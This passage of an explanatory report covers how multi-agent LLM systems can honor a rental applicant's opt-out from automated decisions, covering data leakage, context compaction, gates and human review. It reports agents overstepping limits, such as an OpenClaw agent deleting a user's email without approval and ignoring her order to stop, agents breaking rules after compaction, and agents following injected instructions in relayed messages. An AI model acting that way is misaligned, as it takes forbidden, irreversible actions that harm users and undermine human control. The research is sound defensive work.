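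In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a subagent returns its answer in a sealed wrapper, and the orchestrator takes on the answer's label only if it opens the wrapper. The intake agent could pass Maria's income to the manager this way without restricting its work on the next application.

### How the arrangement of agents affects where data goes

Gregory and colleagues measured over-marking in a simulation without language models. Each task consisted of tool calls divided among agents, and an agent that received restricted data stayed restricted for the rest of the task. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central hub increased the share of restricted calls by about five percentage points over the best possible arrangement of connections, because the hub picked up each label and passed it on with whatever it relayed next. Connecting all the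 agents directly matched the best result, but the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced over-marking. No arrangement eliminated over-marking, and they concluded that approved label removal is also necessary.

The intake agent is a hub of this kind. If it relays Maria's income figure and then delegates work on the next applicant, that work also gets Maria's label. The property manager can prevent this by starting a new intake run for each application.

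The simulated agents passed on only what the next step needed. In October, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reported that real models often pass on more. The researchers used 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law, each with a private detail and rules about who could have it. They ran every scenario with its original two agents and then in five larger arrangements, in which the added agents weren't permitted to receive the detail. The table shows how often the detail reached the added agents in runs without an attacker, with the model Qwen3-32B and the agent framework LangGraph.

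| Arrangement | Agents | Detail reached an added agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 2 | 0%, since there were no added agents |
| One coordinator with workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Agents exchanging messages as equals | 4, 7 or 10 | 44.1% to 45.6% |
| Two-level hierarchy | 7 | 49.9% |

With a simulated attacker, the figure for the hierarchy rose to as much as 52.2%, but the share of scenarios with any unauthorized disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in every arrangement. Adding agents mainly changed who received the detail, and ten equal agents were no worse than four.

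The model and the framework mattered at least as much as the arrangement. In the larger arrangements, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed the detail to added agents in 9.3% to 11.5% of scenarios, and GPT-5-mini did so in 57.1% to 65.8%. When the detail had to pass through an intermediate agent in the hierarchy, it arrived in 60.3% of runs with LangGraph but only 2.8% with AutoGen. Ogundoyin and Ikram suggest that LangGraph's agents share a store of information, whereas AutoGen's have to repeat the detail in each message. An operator that changes its framework should check again where its data goes.

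Forwarding also depended on the type of data. Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded account numbers or dates of birth, but it forwarded criminal history 63.6% of the time. So a letter in which Maria explains an old conviction could spread further than her bank details.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter that looks for private details in each message and removes those the recipient isn't allowed to see. It cut unauthorized disclosures from 96.7% to 29.25% and kept 94.1% of the permitted ones. Of the remaining unauthorized disclosures, 95.5% were details the filter had failed to recognize. This is a good reason to label Maria's data when it arrives instead of trying to recognize it after a model has reworded it.

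### Embeddings, caches and memory

Derived data can also outlast the run that produced it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys the places where agents keep personal data, including search indexes and long-term memory.

A search index often stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. If the property manager has indexed applicants' letters, an agent can search for "steady income, no pets" and find Maria's letter without opening her case. Embeddings don't make her anonymous, since Lahjouji and Colaco report that attackers can recover text from them. The index should store a case number and label with each embedding, and the search software should exclude restricted cases before the agent sees the results.

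A cache keeps the answer to an earlier request so that software doesn't have to compute it again. Suppose the screening vendor caches scores for 30 days. Maria opts out, and a week later an agent requests her score for another flat. A rule against calculating scores wouldn't stop the vendor from returning the old one, so the rule has to cover retrieving scores too.

Long-term memory is harder to control because agents decide what to write in it. After this week's run, the ranking agent might save a note that "M. Lopez has irregular deposits", or a general lesson such as "applicants with irregular deposits often rank low". The note about Maria could influence her lease renewal a year later. The general lesson doesn't mention her but may be partly based on her file. Each entry should therefore list the cases it came from, so the property manager can find and block the relevant entries when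 someone opts out. A lesson based on hundreds of files could reasonably qualify for approved label removal, but one based on three probably couldn't.

Labels can follow memory that an agent keeps in files. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a monitor inside the operating system. When a labeled program writes a file, the monitor stores the label with the file and passes it to any program that later opens the file. To limit over-marking, the monitor starts each independent prompt without the labels from earlier prompts. It could therefore miss data that a program keeps in its working memory between prompts.

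Blocking an entry is easier than deleting everything derived from it. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control in the work they surveyed that fully meets the duty to delete or revoke data already in an agent's memory. An opt-out from automated decisions doesn't require deletion, so the property manager can honor Maria's opt-out by blocking its agents' access to the entries.

### Scores from before the opt-out

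If the vendor scored Maria before she opted out, section 7221 lets the property manager keep the score. But ranking her with it after the opt-out would be a new use of her information in an automated decision, which the company has to stop no matter how old the score is.

It is less clear whether the leasing manager may look at the score when personally deciding Maria's case. California's rules would probably allow it, but the SCHUFA ruling makes it riskier in the European Union. Maria's registry entry is stricter than both because it rules out scoring altogether.

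The safest course is to hide the score from the manager as well as from the agents. A manager who sees a low score before opening the file may read everything in it more skeptically, and nobody could measure that effect afterwards. The company can keep the score in restricted storage in case Maria disputes it or a regulator asks about it. The manager can still use the income figure, whether the subagent calculated it before or after Maria opted out, because she agreed to let software total her income.

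## Whether agents keep to an opt-out stated in their instructions

The simplest way for the property manager to honor Maria's refusal is to write it into the agents' instructions: "Do not score, rank or decide case A-2093. Send it to the leasing manager." This requires no new software, but it works only if the instruction stays in the context window and the model keeps following it. Several groups of researchers tested both conditions in 2026. They mostly studied rules that users or companies set for an agent, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. Like Maria's refusal, these rules must stop a model from doing something it would otherwise do.

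### An agent that lost an instruction to wait

The best-known failure of this kind happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, she says she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and told it not to act until she approved. This had worked in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. It started running commands to delete old messages and kept going when she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer it was using and ended the program.

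The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to Yue and records only an attempt to delete her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files and did not know whether she had missed one.

An experiment makes her explanation more plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions in which they gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar task and the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context reached 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the harness compacted it. A scripted message such as "continue" then restarted the work without approving any deletions.

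The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. Only 25 of the summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell to 13. Repeating Maria's refusal would therefore help, but an agent can still break an instruction it received one message earlier.

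### How often summaries drop a rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether this happens with other models and rules. Each of the nine scenarios began with a rule, continued with routine work and ended with a request that would break the rule. In one, the rule banned email to outsiders, and the final request was to send a contract to an external lawyer. Ordinary software checked whether the agent's final tool call did what the rule prohibited. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did. Each figure for a single model is based on 27 runs.

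| Model | No rule given | Rule still visible | Rule given, then one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Two models broke the rule more often after compaction than when they had never received the rule. Chen suggests this is because the summary omits the rule and presents the pending task as normal work. With so few runs, chance could also explain the difference, especially for Kimi K2.5, where it is three runs.

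The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Three judge models checked 81 of the summaries and, by majority vote, found the rule in 18. The agent broke the rule in none of those 18 runs and in 40% of the other 63. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A property manager who switched to a cheaper model for summaries could make the agents less reliable without changing the agents.

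Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the five company rules, such as a spending limit of $100, but by only 6 points for four rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Maria's refusal is closer to a company rule, because ranking rental applicants is ordinary work that a model has no general reason to avoid.

Where the rule is placed also affects whether an agent keeps to it. Many harnesses preserve the system message, which contains the agent's standing instructions, and compact everything else. In a test with three models, Chen found no increase in violations when the company rules were in a preserved system message. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool's output. The property manager should therefore put the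 refusal in the system message of every agent that handles Maria's case. This takes some planning, because the orchestrator normally gives a subagent its task in an ordinary message, and a refusal stored in Maria's file reaches the agent as a tool's output.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the 30% figure probably overstates the risk from a single compaction with a longer summary. As the word limit on summaries fell from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But long runs can involve several compactions, and in a separate test the violation rate reached 78% after four.

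Wang and colleagues also ran a broader test, inserting instructions into long records of chats, tool use and web research. When the instruction came at the start of a 100,000-token record, the summaries kept it only 17% of the time on average. The rate depended heavily on length, and for some models it reached about 90% with a 10,000-token record of tool use. Summaries were least likely to keep instructions about how to carry out a task. Maria's refusal is partly such an instruction, because she is telling the landlord how to reach a decision.

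Both studies found that keeping the rules outside the summary works much better than asking a model to preserve them in it. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect instructions from the user's messages in a separate list, which the harness added after each summary. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, the agents followed the instruction 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54% with the summary alone. Chen copied the exact rule back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in the main test. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a further test, so the copied rule didn't make them overcautious. The software that copies Maria's limits from the registry into messages could also restore them after each compaction.

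### Why ordinary task scores can hide the loss

Both studies used artificial conversations or small tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that worked for hours on difficult projects. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. Three rules against cheating forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or submit anything derived from the original.

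On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction, about two after the tenth, and 2.65 after the thirtieth. This happened even though the harness's instructions explicitly said to keep "constraints" in each summary. A later summary can use only what the previous one contains, so a lost rule rarely returns. Part of the increase may come from the mix of models, though, because the tenth-compaction figure includes only runs that lasted that long.

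Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues couldn't tell whether the missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating they observed had begun before the first compaction.

The task scores showed little sign of these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted their context early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information is stored. An agent that forgets which parts of a program it has finished can check its files. The rules against cheating were only in the context window, but the program can pass its tests even if the agent forgets them.

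The same pattern appeared in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. An AI judge compared 269 of the users' instructions with the next summary and found that 81% were still there. The summaries were missing 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, compared with 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer more evidence in *CompAct-Bench* that stored files make up for a poor summary. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted each one partway, and had the agent continue from a summary. The agent then completed only 56.7% of the tasks on average. The later they interrupted a coding task, the more often the agent finished it, because more of the code was already saved. In web research, where the findings were mostly in the context window, later interruptions led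 to more failures. But the harness repeated the agent's original instructions after each summary, so even this test couldn't detect whether a summary had dropped a rule.

A leasing office could easily make the same mistake. If it measures its agents by how many applications they process and how quickly, a run that loses Maria's refusal and ranks all 20 applicants scores higher than one that ranks 19 and leaves her file for an employee. The office would have to count the restricted cases separately to notice the error.

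### Prohibitions that fade while the model can still see them

An instruction can also lose its effect while it is still in the context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave 12 models a simulated software fault to investigate. Early in the conversation, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required it to write something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a report covered by all eight rules.

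In the most striking result, which covers one rule and one model, Mistral Large 3 avoided bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage's explanation is that the model tends to imitate its earlier answers, which contain the required phrase, whereas following a prohibition leaves nothing to imitate. The model also has to attend to a rule that gets further back as the conversation grows.

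The paper's title overstates how general the pattern is. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four of the 12 models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule throughout. Qwen 3.5 became much worse at avoiding bullet points, but Nemotron's results went up and down. Most of the other prohibitions held up well, including bans on headings and on the word "however". Some requirements failed too. For example, Qwen often omitted a phrase it was supposed to put at the end of every answer. All eight rules concerned formatting, so it is unclear how quickly a model would stop following a ban on ranking someone.

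It would still be sensible to word Maria's refusal as an action for the agent to take, such as "Send case A-2093 to the leasing manager." If the agent then noted in her file that it had done so, the note would keep the instruction in recent text. But the note wouldn't prove that the agent had left her out of the ranking. An agent could write "sent to manager" and rank Maria anyway, just as Mistral Large 3, in Gamage's test, included the required incident number in the same reports in which it used forbidden bullet points.

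### When each agent has only part of the job

Splitting the work among agents gives each one a shorter context, which should reduce both problems. However, in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that across 12 business tasks, teams of agents achieved more of the business goals than single agents but behaved less ethically.

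Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and repeated most setups about 30 times.

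With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's performance on its own, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

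Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, so they found fewer dangerous errors. When they did find one, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as another agent's job. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

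The property manager's workflow divides responsibility in a similar way. Each agent could do its own job correctly while nobody checks whether Maria's file should have been in the ranking. Giving all five agents her refusal and telling each one that it is responsible for it may not fix this. In the sepsis task, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review each other's work.

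In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and gave one programmer responsibility for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. In the leasing office, one agent could check every restricted case before the letters go out, with the authority to hold them. That agent would still be a language model with the weaknesses described above, so an operator would also want a gate that doesn't depend on a model.

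The comparison is limited because the sepsis agents had to balance two goals, while honoring Maria's refusal involves no such trade-off. All five models also came from one company, Anthropic.

### Customer-service agents and company policy

Simulated customer service is closer to the leasing office, because the simulated agent has to follow an organization's written policy while dealing with individual people. τ²-bench, a widely used test, covers airlines, shops and telephone companies. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), the agent has to refuse requests that the policy prohibits and carry out others correctly. The test checks the final state of the company's database and what the agent told the customer.

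Checking only the final state can miss a violation along the way. As *CXBench* (2026) points out, an agent might process a return correctly without first asking the customer to confirm it, even though the policy requires this. Its 120 tasks, in areas such as banking, insurance and healthcare, therefore also test whether the agent followed the required process. Similarly, if the agents ranked Maria first and offered her the flat, the outcome would please her, but the property manager would still have ignored her refusal.

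Researchers often find violations when they check for every one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) uses a newer version of the same test and reports at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small, cheap models, and a run counts as a violation even if the agent broke only one minor rule. On a different set of tasks, the larger GLM-5.2 broke a policy in 8 of 60 runs.

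*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) provides a more relevant measure because it tests agents that work with a company's customer records, and 165 of its tasks include something the agent must not do or change. Nemotron Super 3 120B had the best result of 16 model runs, respecting all the prohibitions in 95.2% of those tasks, but it ranked only 14th for completing tasks overall. It may have attempted fewer actions, including forbidden ones, though the benchmark wasn't designed to show this. Either way, an operator can't assume that the model that completes the most tasks is also the best at respecting opt-outs.

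Researchers also have trouble judging whether an agent followed a policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automated methods with human judgments on τ²-bench. The methods' agreement scores ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, all below the 0.688 that a method would have scored by calling every run compliant. The human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time. The paper recommends breaking policies into conditions that software can check against each step of a run. Maria's refusal suits this approach because software can easily check whether an agent requested a score for case A-2093.

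### How small losses add up

A failure rate that looks acceptable for one handoff can be serious for a whole workflow. Suppose Maria's refusal has to survive six handoffs between the registry and the final letter. If each handoff keeps it with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that it survives all six is p⁶:

| Each handoff keeps the refusal | All six keep it | Failures per 1,000 opted-out people |
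|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 265 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 59 |
| 99.83% | 99% | 10 |

In practice, the handoffs are unlikely to be fully independent. A vaguely worded refusal might be hard for every agent to pass on, so the same cases would tend to fail at several handoffs. If each handoff is 95% reliable, the share of cases that end correctly lies between 70% and 95%. It would be 70% if no two handoffs failed for the same person, and 95% if they all failed for the same people.

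The calculation also assumes that every agent obeys a refusal it receives. If agents obey it 98% of the time, each step succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, and 65% of cases get through all six steps correctly. But an agent that loses the refusal doesn't always violate it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had dropped the instruction.

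Maria probably won't be that lucky. The agent in the inbox experiment could continue its task by suggesting more deletions, but the ranking agent's only job is to rank the applicants it receives. If her refusal is missing and her record is in the table, the agent will almost certainly rank her.

These figures apply when each agent copies the refusal from the previous agent, not when software looks it up in the registry at every step.

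### What a test of opt-outs would contain

None of the evaluations described here tests whether agents honor one person's refusal to have a machine decide their case. They show that an instruction can disappear or lose its effect, but their failure rates don't apply directly to Maria's case. A run that handles 20 short applications may finish without any compaction, especially if the model has a large context window. Several of the tested models are also older or smaller than those a property manager could buy now.

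Other differences make Maria's position worse. The rules in these studies usually applied to everything the agent did, but hers applies to one file out of 20, and the agent has to process the others normally. Yue could also shut her agent down when she saw it deleting messages, but Maria can't, and the employee who started the run may never have read her refusal.

A direct test could use a simulated leasing office with the same five agents and batches of 20 invented applications, one or two of them from people who had opted out. The researchers would run each batch under several conditions:

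| Condition | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Nobody has opted out | How often the agents rank the person when nothing prevents it |
| The refusal is in the instructions of a short run | Whether the agents follow it while it is recent |
| The same refusal after one, four and ten compactions | How much summaries weaken it |
| The same refusal after two, four and six handoffs | How much is lost between agents |
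| "Do not rank" or "send to the manager" | Whether the wording matters |
| Software restates the refusal at every step | How much of the loss this prevents |

Ordinary software could do most of the grading by checking whether any agent requested a score for the opted-out person, put them in the ordered list, or sent them a letter before a manager had decided. It should also look for their income in tables that don't give their name. The researchers could detect less obvious influence by repeating a run with a different income for that person. If the order of the other 19 applicants changed more than it does between runs with identical data, the agents probably used that person's data.

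The test should also penalize agents that refuse too much. Maria allowed software to total her income, so an agent that won't open her bank statements is applying her opt-out too broadly. An agent that sends all 20 files to the manager would never violate an opt-out, but it would be useless to the leasing office. The manager also has to receive Maria's file, because an agent that quietly drops her application denies her the human decision she asked for.

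A test of whether agents keep to a refusal needs tasks that give them a reason to break each part of it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes counting how many of a policy's rules are put at risk in at least a given number of tasks. For Maria, some tasks should give the agents a reason to score her, others to rank her, and others to send a decision without the manager. A request to "rank everyone by Friday" would test her refusal better than a request to summarize her references.

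Chen's models never broke a visible rule in 27 runs each, but a model that broke it 10% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of producing that result. To show with 95% confidence that an entire workflow honors at least 99% of opt-outs, researchers would need about 300 independent runs without a failure. If they tested the six handoffs separately, each would have to be 99.83% reliable, and showing that would take about 1,800 runs per handoff. Testing the whole workflow therefore takes far fewer runs, though the operator would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the harness or the way it writes summaries.

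## Blocking automated steps and handing the case to a human

A gate is ordinary software outside the model that allows or blocks a step before it runs. If an agent loses the record of Maria's refusal, it can still request her screening score, but the gate blocks the request. Blocking the score leaves Maria without a decision, so the operator also needs a way to hand her case to a person.

### How a gate handles a call

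Suppose the ranking agent calls a tool named `rank_applicants` for 20 cases, including Maria's case, A-2093. The gate then works through five steps:

1. It receives the call from the harness, which waits for an answer before running the tool.
2. It identifies the people concerned from the case numbers in the call. If there are no case numbers, it blocks the call.
3. It looks up all 20 numbers in the opt-out registry and finds a restriction on one.
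4. It classifies the step from a table that staff have written, in which `rank_applicants` counts as ranking.
5. It runs the tool for the other 19 applicants and puts Maria's file in the leasing manager's queue.

Blocking the whole call instead would let one opt-out stop the week's work. The gate should also return a note such as "A-2093: with the leasing manager", so that the agent doesn't try again or record that Maria has withdrawn.

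*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a working gate called the Open Agent Passport. The gate checks that the agent's credential is active and covers the requested action, then compares the call's details with the rules for that action. The check doesn't use a model, so the same call always gets the same decision. The median check took 53 milliseconds in 1,000 trials. The specification defines three possible decisions: allow, deny and escalate to a person. Maria needs escalation, but the software doesn't implement it yet.

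Uchibeke, whose employer develops the software, also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could trick an agent into a forbidden action. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under permissive rules, and in none of 879 attempts under restrictive ones. The second result is weak evidence that the gate is useful, because a gate that blocked every action would get the same result.

Another design hides forbidden tools from the agent. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), models didn't reliably follow a written list of the tools they could use, but a proxy that hid the other tools reduced unauthorized calls to zero. Hiding tools would suit a run that handles only Maria's case. In a weekly batch, the ranking agent needs its tool for everyone else, so the gate has to check the case numbers in each call.

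The rules should also be ordered so that a general rule allowing the ranking agent to use the ranking tool doesn't override Maria's refusal. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that has a built-in gate and, for this reason, keeps restrictions for a particular run in a separate layer.

A gate cannot block steps that bypass it, such as a comparison the model makes within its context window. The gate therefore has to control which agents can open the file of a person who has opted out, as well as which can score or rank that person.

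### When the gate can't get an answer

Most designs block a call when the gate can't complete its check. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for such gates, requires every component to deny the call when an error occurs. The Open Agent Passport does the same by default, but an operator can set it to allow these calls during development or migration, and it logs that choice.

Blocking a step must not turn into rejecting the applicant. If the registry is offline and the gate refuses to order a score, the letter agent might treat the missing score as a failed check and send Maria a rejection. The gate should mark the case as waiting and block letters about any waiting case. An employee could decide these cases by hand, but at 20 minutes each, 200 cases would take about 67 hours.

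An orchestrator may find a new tool, such as `applicant_insights`, that isn't in the gate's table. The safer default is to block unknown tools for restricted cases until an employee has classified them. Having a model classify them from their descriptions would bring back the unreliability that the gate was supposed to remove.

### Standard interceptors for MCP

Companies build their own gates, which often don't work with one another's software. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) working group is trying to fix this with "interceptors". According to the group's *Interceptors Charter*, a validator inspects a message and passes or fails it, while a mutator changes it. The group started in April 2026, and its charter lists the proposal as a draft. *ADR-005*, from a separate software project called MCP Hangar, records that a revised version has replaced the original proposal.

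*Interceptors for MCP* (Degiorgio and Chan, 2026) describes the order in which interceptors run at Bloomberg, the financial data company. Outgoing messages go through the mutators one at a time, then through all the validators in parallel, so the validators check the message that will actually be sent. Incoming messages go through the validators first. For the outgoing ranking call, a mutator could remove Maria's row, and a validator could then confirm that no restricted case remained.

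Large gateways already handle this volume of traffic. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes a system in front of more than 1,100 tools. In one week of October 2026, the system handled about 1.6 million calls from employees and their agent, plus several million from automated jobs. When the agent acts for an employee, both must have permission to call a restricted tool. Neither check would protect Maria, since the leasing employee and the ranking agent may both have permission to rank applicants. Honoring her opt-out requires a further check on the person whose data is in the call.

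Some access-control systems also consider how data reached a tool. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each agent, tool and database and set rules for the paths between them. Their software can block a path, allow it or ask the user. It completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, whereas an earlier system that isolated every tool lost up to 34% of those tasks. A property manager could use such a rule to block the path from a restricted file to the vendor's scoring tool, if it labeled individual cases rather than the whole applicant database.

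An agent can also combine permitted steps to do something forbidden. For example, it might read 20 incomes with one tool and write a sorted list with another, without calling `rank_applicants`. *AGENTCAP* (2026) includes rules against such combinations and notes that MCP's authorization rules don't standardize them.

### Blocking forbidden uses and keeping permitted ones

A gate for Maria has to block her score and still let her income figure reach the manager. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) proposes testing both requirements together. Each test pairs a forbidden use of some data with a permitted use that the task needs. The system passes only if it blocks the forbidden use and completes the permitted one.

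Their main experiment concerned data split among several agents. For example, one agent has "12", another has "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A gate that looks for the whole code in each message finds nothing. The researchers ran the same proposed actions through two gates, one that checked messages separately and one that checked them together.

| | Messages checked separately | Messages checked together |
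|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions that went ahead | 413 of 480 | 0 of 480 |
| Permitted uses completed | 459 of 480 | 459 of 480 |

Checking the messages together did not reduce the amount of permitted work completed. But the researchers built these cases so that every separate check would miss the data, so 413 out of 480 is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice. When models wrote the messages themselves, only 3 of 60 pairs contained the forbidden data when combined.

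In the leasing office, one message might contain Maria's name and a temporary file number, and another might contain the same file number and her income. Neither message contains "A-2093". A gate would need the lineage record that connects the two messages to detect that a request to score the file in the second message is a request to score Maria.

A second experiment tested whether a gate could distinguish two items of the same type of data with opposite permissions. A review that only recognized types of sensitive data usually withheld the forbidden item, but it never passed the test because it also left out the permitted one. When Zhang and colleagues linked each permission to a particular item and had ordinary software enforce it, the system passed about 99% of the time and released no forbidden item word for word in 2,304 trials. The test didn't count paraphrases, which matter more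 for Maria because "she earns too little for this flat" reveals something about her income without giving the figure.

The gate still depended on recognizing the data. When nearly every agent held a piece of a record, the software failed to connect the pieces in 19 of 168 runs, although all the information was there, and it let the action proceed. Blocking everything it failed to recognize would have stopped permitted uses as well.

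The researchers also tried the gate on 24 tool-use tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a relayed message contained an instruction to do something forbidden in addition to the agent's real job. The gate reduced the number of tasks in which the agent took the forbidden action from 21 to zero, and raised the number that met the benchmark's standard for useful work from 9 to 21. Much of this rise came from how the benchmark scores side effects. In one task, the agent created the right lunch appointment with or without the gate, but without it the agent also forwarded a private email, which counted as a failure. Four of the 24 runs with the gate still ended in some security violation. In an exploratory comparison with the model Qwen, the gate blocked the forbidden actions but reduced useful work.

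### Which of Maria's steps amount to deciding

The gate's classification table is the hardest part to write because "AI" covers everything from reading a PDF to choosing a tenant. Two tests separate most clerical steps from deciding ones. A step counts as deciding if its output contains a judgment about the applicant that isn't in the original documents, or if anything happens to the application before an employee has read those documents.

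| Step | Example for Maria | Clerical if | Deciding if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | "March 3: deposit, $1,575" | An employee can check it against the statement | Software rejects the application because it can't read a page |
| Totaling income | $3,150 a month | The manager considers it with the rest of the file | A filter drops everyone below $3,600 |
| Summarizing | Half a page on her references | It quotes the references and the manager reads them | The manager reads only the summary |
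| Scoring | 583 | Never, for someone who refused scoring | The score is a judgment of the applicant |
| Ranking | 14th of 20 | Never, for someone who refused ranking | The order determines whose file the manager opens |

The income row is awkward because the arithmetic is the same in both cases. If the rent is $1,200 and the landlord requires three times that in income, a spreadsheet formula could reject Maria on its own, and California's exclusion for spreadsheets would then no longer apply. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency refused to exempt software that searches applications for particular terms. The rules cover such software if a business uses it to make a significant decision without human involvement. The agency took the same view of AI agents that automate routine business tasks.

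So the gate has to classify a step by where its output will go as well as by the tool's name. A step may send "$3,150" to the leasing manager but not to the filter.

Even calculating the total takes some judgment. The income subagent has to decide whether a $400 transfer from Maria's sister counts as income, and whether to average three months or twelve. The landlord can keep this step clerical by writing down rules for these decisions and showing the manager each deposit the subagent counted or left out.

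Summaries cause more trouble because they necessarily omit things. "Irregular income, one late payment" might be accurate and still leave out the landlord's remark that Maria paid the next morning. Her registry entry permits software to total her income but doesn't cover summaries. The gate should block them until somebody asks her, and the manager can read the three references without help.

### What counts as human involvement

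The California Privacy Protection Agency counts a human as involved only if the reviewer understands the software's output, analyzes it with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose the manager's screen shows only "Maria Lopez: 583" and two buttons. The manager has full authority to press either one, but can't analyze her bank statements or references because they aren't on the screen. The landlord could hardly argue these documents are irrelevant, since its own agents used them. A link to the full file helps only if the manager opens it. The manager may also fail the first condition if nobody has explained what lowers a score to 583 or how often such scores are wrong.

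Some commenters wanted the agency to state that reviewers need enough time and resources. The agency replied that analyzing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources, and that a business can't exempt itself by certifying that a human was involved. It also said that a reviewer doesn't have to examine all the information. The regulations give no minimum time, but a manager who approves 200 decisions in an hour has 18 seconds for each, which would be difficult to defend.

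The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped its draft wording on software whose output is "a key factor" in a human's decision. As a result, a manager can meet all three conditions and still give the score more weight than everything else in Maria's file. How much protection human involvement offers therefore depends on how reviewers behave after they see a score.

### How far reviewers defer to automated advice

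In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Having the scan in front of them didn't prevent radiologists from deferring to wrong suggestions.

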